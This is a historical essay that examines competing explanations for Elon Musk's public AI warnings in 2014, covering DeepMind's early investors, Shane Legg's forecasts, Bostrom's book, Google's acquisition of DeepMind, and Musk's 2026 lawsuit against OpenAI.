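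### Who buys shares in an AGI company

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a river town are afraid of floods. When the mayor asks for volunteers to read the river gauge, ten of the 50 come forward, along with ten other residents who like being outdoors. A reporter finds that half the gauge readers fear a flood, compared with one in twenty townspeople, and concludes that they saw the water rising. But they would give the same answers if the water level had not changed in years. To find out whether reading the gauge had made anyone afraid, the reporter would have to ask what the volunteers thought before they started, or check whether any of the ten who liked being outdoors had become afraid.

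DeepMind's investors were at least as unusual as these volunteers. Mallaby told Ferriss that in 2010 AI could not recognize a photo of a cat, and that most people thought Hassabis's plan was crazy. DeepMind had no product and no goal other than AGI, so only someone who thought AGI was possible had a reason to buy shares, and that person had probably already wondered what AGI would do to the world. The same belief could therefore lead a person both to invest and to worry, without the investment causing the worry.

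Early exposure to these ideas did not make every investor a pessimist. Thiel's main fear in 2009 was that the technology would take too long, and Mallaby says Nosek was looking for the next Elon Musk when he met Hassabis. If the ideas came before the investments, we have reason to expect that DeepMind's early shareholders took AGI seriously, but not that any particular one would speak out.

Journalists add another filter, because they look for what Musk and Tallinn have in common only after both men have become known for their warnings. People with no known stake in DeepMind were also worried at the time. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), reports that Stephen Hawking echoed Bostrom's warning and that Bill Gates recommended his book. Gates may have heard of the book through Musk's tweet, but he evidently didn't need shares in DeepMind to find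 the argument convincing.

DeepMind may still have had something alarming to show its investors, but their fear is poor evidence that it did.

### Shane Legg's forecasts

The best evidence that worry about AI came before DeepMind comes from Legg, one of its founders. He finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and received a $10,000 prize bearing the name of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's charity. In a 2009 talk, he forecast superintelligence by 2030 and admitted that he had no safeguard to offer. Mallaby told Ferriss that this talk caused the founding of DeepMind. Legg based his forecast on better algorithms, the growing amount of data online and faster computers, all of which his audience could have looked up. DeepMind did not exist yet, so he cannot have relied on its results.

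Legg gave more detail in 2011, when he answered questions from an interviewer who was emailing experts about AI risk. DeepMind was then no more than 15 months old. Assuming no war or other disaster got in the way, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and that he doubted anyone had a good estimate.

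These answers make Musk's forecast of November 2014 look less like inside information. A straight line between Legg's figures for 2018 and 2028 gives about a one in three chance of human-level AI by November 2024, when Musk's ten years ran out. That is roughly three times the median estimate of the leading AI scientists, though Musk, who said "at most" ten years, was much more confident than Legg. Someone who trusted Legg over the average professor would have expected AGI fairly soon, even without seeing any of DeepMind's work. We don't know whether Musk read Legg's answers, but he could have heard something similar from Hassabis.

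The interviewer also asked Legg what achievement would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Legg thought researchers would be getting close once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one game to another. Two years later, DeepMind's Atari agent met part of this description, but it did not transfer what it learned between games.

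An investor who knew about this milestone would have seen the Breakout video as more than a clever trick. He might even have expected human-level AI in five years, though only if he overlooked the agent's inability to transfer what it learned from one game to another. We can only guess that something like this happened to Musk. If it did, both explanations are partly right, because the video would have alarmed him only in combination with an idea that predated the agent.

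A second interview after DeepMind's first results would have been a good test of whether the laboratory had changed Legg's opinion of the risks since 2011. The interviewer tried to arrange one after the sale to Google to ask him about this, but Legg replied that DeepMind was not talking to the media.

Legg's answers suggest why he helped to found an AGI company despite these fears. When the interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought a purely abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky.

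In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) tells a fable about the same dilemma. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow wants to learn how to tame owls first, but most of the others fly off to search, and the few who stay behind discover how hard it is to study taming without an owl. Bostrom dedicates the book to the cautious sparrow and his followers. Legg understood the danger as well as they did, but he still set out to build advanced AI.

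### Hassabis and the Singularity Summit

DeepMind's founders also looked for money among people who already believed in AGI. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit of August 2010, where he hoped to meet Thiel. Hassabis has never said why he wanted Thiel, and he turned down Hodson's interview requests, so this account of his motive depends on other sources, most of them anonymous. But approaching Thiel made sense if, as Hodson writes, Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did.

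Investors chose DeepMind, but the founders also chose which investors to approach, which makes the selection problem worse. Thiel's firm supplied most of the money in the first round, and Musk later met Hassabis at one of the firm's conferences. Tallinn's concern about AI came from Yudkowsky, and Legg's prize carried the name of Yudkowsky's institute. Legg, Thiel, Musk and Tallinn were therefore connected to one another, or to the same institute, in ways that did not depend on anything DeepMind had built.

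Hassabis fits the explanation less well. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had wanted to build superintelligence since he was about 17. In his late teens he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and machines, and became convinced that a big enough computer could do whatever a human brain does. Hodson reports that in 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". He went to their conference to raise money and gave a talk there about neuroscience.

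Hassabis did share one of that crowd's assumptions. Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order in which a single agency makes the most important decisions, and Mallaby applies the word to Hassabis's hope that one team of elite scientists, working in a secluded research centre, would build superintelligence safely. The reviewer also notes that Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's from his school days, was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to secure a safety board from Google. DeepMind thus came only partly from the circle around the Singularity Institute. Legg had links to it before the company existed, but Hassabis had independently arrived at the goal of building AGI.

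### The two books Musk recommended

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Barrat's *Our Final Invention* in August 2014. Bostrom's book was published too late to have set off his warnings.

| Musk's remark in 2014 | *Our Final Invention* | *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| January, Huffington Post | Out for three to four months | Not yet published |
| 17 June, CNBC | Out for eight and a half months | 16 days before British publication |
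| 2–3 August, Twitter | Out for ten months | Out in Britain for a month, not yet in the United States |
| 8 October, spam filter | Out for a year | Out in both countries |

In *Superintelligence*, a post of 16 July on the Extropians' mailing list, BillK (2014) gave the book's British publication date as 3 July and the American one as 3 September. The Extropians were technology enthusiasts whose online discussions Bostrom had joined in 1996. NetGalley's *Superintelligence* (2014), a listing on a site where publishers offer review copies, also gives 3 September, two days later than the date Newcomb reported. The listing doesn't show that Musk had a review copy, but he could have ordered the British edition in July.

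Bostrom's book was published too late to prompt Musk's remarks in January and June, but Bostrom may have influenced them in conversation. He includes Musk among 60 people he thanks for "extensive discussions" that helped to clarify his thinking, though "extensive" may be a polite exaggeration in a list that long. The printers needed the acknowledgments before the book went on sale on 3 July, so the two men had almost certainly talked before the CNBC interview on 17 June, perhaps months or years earlier. Musk is less likely to have read a draft, because Bostrom separately thanks 11 people for especially detailed comments and does not include him.

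The list also includes Hassabis, Legg, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, as well as Price, Rees and Tegmark, who founded institutes with Tallinn. Two founders of DeepMind and two of its shareholders had discussed the subject with the same Oxford philosopher before his book came out. The list does not show who influenced whom, or which of these conversations came before the investments.

According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom did not intend the book to be deeply original. His contribution was to apply the rigour of academic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. This could still have been useful to Musk, who was already worried but in June had cited only a film. In August he compared AI with nuclear weapons, a comparison Khatchadourian also draws in his summary of the book. By October Musk was talking about utility functions. His spam filter example illustrated what Bostrom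 calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves the goal its programmers set by means they would never have wanted. Musk seems to have taken better arguments from the book. He evidently thought well of Bostrom's work, since $1.5 million of the $10 million he gave in 2015 was for a centre that Bostrom led.

Musk cannot have taken his deadline from Bostrom's book. Bostrom writes in the preface that his argument does not depend on an imminent breakthrough, and that nobody can predict the date with any precision. He thinks it "somewhat likely" that it will come this century. He also warns in the first chapter that "this is not a book about 'technological acceleration' or 'exponential growth'", whereas Musk told Edge three months after recommending the book that growth in AI was close to exponential.

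NetGalley gives 1 October 2013 as the publication date of Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. That is before any of Musk's known public warnings, so the book could have influenced them. It probably came too late to influence his investment, because three of the four allotments in which he could have bought his shares took place before October, and Hassabis had already made the argument to him in 2012.

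We don't know when Musk read the book. On NetGalley, the publisher says he named it one of five books everyone should read about the future, but doesn't say when. His known recommendation dates from August 2014. If he read it soon after it came out, it may help explain why he began to speak publicly in January, but if he read it in the summer along with Bostrom's book, it explains no more than Bostrom's does.

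### Why Musk listened to Hassabis

The age of these arguments is a serious problem for the ideas-first explanation. Good and Yudkowsky had published them years before 2012, and Thiel was funding a conference on the subject, yet in Isaacson's account AI was not on Musk's list of threats until Hassabis raised it. If the arguments alone were enough to worry Musk, they should have worried him earlier. He apparently found them credible only when he heard them from the head of a working laboratory.

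Tallinn's reputation in software had a similar effect on Price. A listener who cannot check the technical side of an argument can reasonably rely on someone who can. If a competent AI developer believes AI could be dangerous, there is probably no simple technical reason to dismiss the idea. Hassabis was also criticizing his own product, which made him more believable than a rival would have been.

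But Hassabis was passing on an argument, not new technical evidence. Legg had warned an audience of much the same danger three years earlier, before DeepMind had produced anything, so Hassabis's warning in the canteen cannot have been a summary of the laboratory's findings. Musk learned that Hassabis took the argument seriously, which was worth knowing, but he learned nothing new about what machines could do. This reply would be weaker if DeepMind's unpublished work had made Hassabis more worried by 2012, which is possible, though nothing in Isaacson's account suggests it.

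Musk also had reason to be careful about treating the agreement of Hassabis, Tallinn and Bostrom as three independent judgments. Bostrom's acknowledgments suggest that they were talking to many of the same people, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than three separate discoveries. Jaron Lanier made a harsher criticism, telling Khatchadourian that the debate was really about religion, though it appeared to be about technology. But he gave no evidence about Musk or Tallinn in particular, and an argument that spreads among acquaintances can still be correct.

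### Access to people and access to results

The disagreement about Hassabis's role is partly about what "access" means. An investor might see a laboratory's unpublished programs, scores or code, or might only be able to ask the founders what they expect and fear. Only the unpublished results can show directly how fast the laboratory is progressing. Conversations are easier to get, since Bostrom had them with Hassabis and Legg as an academic, and Legg had already made many of his opinions public.

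Tallinn had both kinds of access, but he attributes his concern only to people and arguments. He must have learned something about DeepMind's results in two years on the board, but he has not cited any of them as a reason to fear AI.

Musk's access to Hassabis, Nosek and Bostrom is also well documented, but apart from his own claims, the only evidence that he saw results is the story of the video. Yet only results could properly support his main claim to inside knowledge, that AI was advancing incredibly fast. He may have seen more than anyone has reported, but "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could also describe a series of conversations. If Hassabis or Nosek told him in 2013 that the work was going faster than they had expected, Musk could have written his email to Edge without examining any results himself.

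## The case that Google's purchase drove Musk to speak publicly

Musk had been discussing AI in private since 2012 but said little about it in public until 2014. According to the Google-purchase explanation, the sale of DeepMind led him to speak out. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Musk lost his shares and whatever influence came with them, and his well-known warnings followed within the year.

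The purchase would explain the timing better than either of the other explanations. Musk could see DeepMind's work best in 2013, when he owned shares and Nosek sat on the board, so if the research itself had driven him to speak, he might have started then. The arguments about superintelligence were older, and Bostrom's book came out after the CNBC interview. The sale happened at about the right time and gave Musk a new reason to speak publicly. A shareholder with a friend on the board can take his worries straight to the founders. Once Musk had lost that position, public opinion and regulation may have looked like his best remaining ways to influence the lab.

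Musk had owned only 3.1% of DeepMind, so he lost little formal power when Google bought it. But *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account of the rivalries among AI's backers, reports that he had broken an informal rule by investing in a company he did not run. Because he made that exception for DeepMind, he probably minded losing it more than the size of his stake would suggest.

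### How Page heard of DeepMind

The fullest accounts of Musk's dealings with Larry Page of Google disagree on several points. These accounts include Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an extract from his biography, and Mallaby's history, as *Book review* summarizes and quotes it.

| Event | Isaacson | Metz and colleagues | Mallaby, in *Book review* |
|---|---|---|---|
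| Page learns of DeepMind | Musk describes it to him in 2012 | He sees a demonstration of the Atari agent | Musk brags to him about his investment |
| Page calls Musk a "specieist" | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Musk's birthday party in July 2015 | No date |
| Musk tries to buy DeepMind | End of 2013 | Not mentioned | Early 2014 |
| Musk's feelings about the sale | "Dismayed" | "Angry at his loss of DeepMind" | "Bitter" a year later |

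If the sale upset Musk, he may have been partly responsible for it. Metz and colleagues, citing three people familiar with the matter, write that Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of 2012. Musk probably bought his shares in 2013. If those dates are right, he could have prompted Google's interest by bragging about his investment only if he did so before making it. The 2012 conversation in Isaacson's version may have been early enough to prompt that interest.

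Page and Hassabis also talked at Musk's birthday party in June 2013, half a year before Musk tried to stop the sale. If Metz and colleagues are right, Google had already been interested in DeepMind for about six months when the party took place, so the idea of buying it cannot have begun there.

### The quarrel over the human species

In Isaacson's account, Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto and raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively in late-night conversations. Page dismissed his concerns. At the birthday party, Musk argued that without safeguards, machines might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since it would simply be the next stage of evolution. He said that if a machine could be conscious, its consciousness would be worth as much as a person's. He accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species, and Musk agreed that he was "pro-human".

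Metz and colleagues describe a similar argument beside a fire pit, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. Page predicted that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", which Musk later described as "the last straw".

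Thiel thought general AI was a long way off and Zuckerberg thought talk of doomsday was irresponsible, but in these accounts Page accepted that machines might replace people and denied that this would be a loss. Evidence of danger might persuade someone who thinks AI is harmless, but no experiment at the lab could have settled a disagreement about what is valuable. If Page meant what he said, Musk had a specific reason to want somebody else to own DeepMind. However, neither account quotes Page giving his own version, and people sometimes defend positions at parties that they would not act on at work.

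If the insult happened in 2013, it could have made Musk dread the sale, but if it happened in July 2015, more than seven months after the Edge email, it cannot have caused any of the warnings of 2014.

The later date is better supported. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two people who were at the party, identify it as Musk's 44th birthday, which fits 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), a report on Musk's court testimony, also dates the exchange to 2015. Isaacson's chronology has another problem. He presents Musk's May 2015 meeting with President Obama as a response to a disappointing meeting of DeepMind's safety board, but Metz and colleagues date the board's meeting to 14 August.

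Musk and Page may have argued at both parties. If there was no insult in 2013, the Google-purchase explanation has to rely on the late-night conversations, which are less well documented. But Musk had evidently come to oppose Page owning DeepMind by the end of that year, because he tried to stop the sale.

### The attempt to outbid Google

According to Isaacson, Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and he and Nosek began looking for money to stop the sale. During a party in Los Angeles, they went into an upstairs closet and spoke to Hassabis on Skype for an hour. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

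This remark is the best evidence for the Google-purchase explanation, because it connects Musk's fear of AI to who was buying DeepMind, and he made it just before the year of his warnings. Isaacson published it almost ten years later, when Musk was setting up xAI to compete with Google and others. Still, the remark fits his decision to look for money, which would be hard to explain if he had no objection to Google.

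At the $650 million that Google offered, Musk and Nosek would have needed about $630 million to buy the 97% of DeepMind that Musk did not own. If Founders Fund had agreed to keep its 27%, they would still have needed more than $450 million, and the new owners would then have had to pay for the research. Thiel had already lost interest in investing. According to *Book review*, it is doubtful that Musk could have raised enough without Thiel, and Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise the computing power he wanted.

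Business Insider reports that the bid never reached DeepMind's board, while Mallaby says Hassabis spurned it. Both accounts can be right if Hassabis discouraged Musk by phone before there was a formal offer for the directors to consider. Nosek was a director, so at least one board member knew what Musk wanted to do.

In the passages that *Book review* quotes, Mallaby portrays Musk as a sore loser. Musk was still bitter a year after the sale, and he went on to call Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Mallaby concludes that if Musk could not build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. Musk's insults support the claim that he resented Hassabis, but the conclusion about what he wanted is Mallaby's interpretation. Musk's investment in Vicarious in March 2014 counts against it, because he was funding another company's AI work two months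 after he lost DeepMind.

Musk's friendship with Page outlasted the dispute over DeepMind. Fortune (2023) reports that in 2014 Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity". Xataka On's *Larry Page Once Considered Giving Elon Musk His Fortune to Colonize Mars* suggests that they stopped speaking after the dispute, but they met at least twice in the summer of 2015. The same article quotes Musk telling the podcaster Lex Fridman, "What really ended our friendship was OpenAI."

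### Musk under oath

Musk gave his fullest account of the quarrel's consequences on 28 April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg reports that he told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". According to Arab News, Musk said he and Page had been very close friends and had talked about AI safety for many hours, until he realized that Page did not care enough about it. "We had to have a counterpoint against Google", he said.

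The testimony explains why Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, but it is much less useful for explaining why he went on television in June 2014. Roytburg writes that his concerns "crystallized" in the 2015 conversation with Page, which would be an odd description of someone who had compared AI to nuclear weapons the summer before. But "crystallized" is her word, and Musk also testified that he had been extremely concerned for a very long time.

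Musk's testimony that Page insulted him for siding with humanity suited his own case. But he had not invented the story for the trial, since Metz and colleagues had published a version of it in 2023, before he sued.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, did not attack Musk's concerns about AGI directly but implied to the jury that they grew sharper whenever "someone else had the wheel". Savitt also asked whether anyone besides Musk had ever claimed that Musk's meeting with Obama was about AI safety.

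On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The jurors decided only that he had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, but did not file until 2024. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022.

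The court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal* (2026) points out. Nor did it have to decide what had motivated Musk in 2014. After the verdict, Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but this was his opinion, not a jury finding. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia reports that xAI has also appealed to that court, but in a separate trade secrets case.

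### Alarm or rivalry

Google's purchase could have moved Musk to speak publicly for either of two reasons. He may have been alarmed on principle that Larry Page, who he thought did not mind the end of humanity, now controlled the world's most ambitious AI laboratory. Or he may have wanted DeepMind for himself and begun to talk about danger once a competitor had it. His attempt to buy the company fits both explanations, because a purchase would have kept DeepMind from Page and given Musk control of it.

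Musk's public statements in 2014 give little support to either reading. A jealous competitor would probably have criticized Google, and he did not. Someone alarmed by Page's indifference would probably have warned that one company, or one man, was gaining too much control over AI, and Musk did not say that either. He talked about machines with badly chosen goals and developers who overestimate their own control, dangers that would have been the same if DeepMind had stayed independent.

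Musk had reasons not to mention Google even if it was on his mind. Page was still his friend, and *Ego, Fear and Money* (ABS News Service, 2023), a longer text of the New York Times article, mentions that Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, was an investor in Tesla. Musk may have thought it wiser to call for regulation of the whole field, which would have restrained Google without his having to name it. He had no AI company of his own when he did so at MIT in October, so he had little to lose from the proposal. Concern about AI and frustration over his failed bid would explain the proposal equally well.

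Musk's email to Edge is harder to reconcile with a grievance, because in it he praised the leading companies' safety efforts. The only company he named was DeepMind, which Google had owned for ten months. If he was furious with Hassabis or thought Page was reckless, he had no obvious need to compliment them in a message he sent to a publisher and apparently did not mean the public to see. He complained that even careful companies might fail, whereas the Google-purchase explanation holds only if he thought the wrong people were in charge.

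Musk may have been more hopeful about Google in 2014 than he was later. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to put Musk on DeepMind's safety board, a promise that would have left him some influence over the lab. This would explain the praise in the email, but it also weakens the idea that Musk spoke publicly because he had no private way to be heard.

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. According to ABS News Service, the attendees included Musk, DeepMind's founders, Page, Brin, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy countless jobs, that the public would blame Google, and that the company would have to share its wealth, perhaps through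 a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

The board never met again, and Musk effectively called it a sham in Isaacson's biography. He had hosted the meeting a month after Page insulted him, which would be strange if he wanted only to damage Google. He may have been making a last attempt to influence DeepMind from inside.

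According to Mallaby, Hassabis came to believe that he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" him by backing OpenAI. His anger is understandable given the dates. Metz and colleagues place the dinner that led to OpenAI a few weeks after the July party, so Musk was discussing a competing laboratory at about the time he hosted the meeting. It is unclear whether he had decided to back one before he heard Google's executives dismiss Suleyman's concerns.

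Other evidence of rivalry comes from later years. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that when Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, he wanted to build AGI very fast because he was afraid of what somebody else would do with it. Achiam objected that a race would be unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk said on the same occasion that catching up mattered most and that he would not work on safety. Both witnesses had large stakes in OpenAI, worth more than $50 million in Achiam's case, so they had reason to want Musk to lose the lawsuit. But Metz and colleagues had reported the "jackass" incident before the lawsuit began.

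Achiam's testimony also suggests that the two readings can both be true. If Musk trusted only himself with AGI, he would have seen every loss of control as a threat to safety, and he could have been sincere each time. Sam Altman expressed a similar view before Musk sued him. According to Isaacson, Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk" but that "he does really care" about humanity's future. At the trial, Altman attributed Musk's attacks on OpenAI to jealousy. His earlier remark deserves more weight because he gained nothing by crediting a critic with good motives.

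None of this shows that Musk would have kept quiet in 2014 if DeepMind had stayed independent. Almost five months passed between the sale and the CNBC interview, and he made his best-known remarks in answer to questions or while recommending a book. The sale may have made him more willing to answer at length, but each occasion had a more immediate cause. Nosek had also tried and failed to stop the sale, and he is not known for warning the public afterwards, so losing DeepMind to Google was not enough by itself to make an investor speak out.

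The explanation does not fit Tallinn. He argued about the danger in a published exchange in 2011 and helped found the Cambridge centre in 2012, while DeepMind was independent and he sat on its board. He lost his seat and his fund's shares in the same sale as Musk, but there is no sign that he tried to buy the company or quarrelled with Page.
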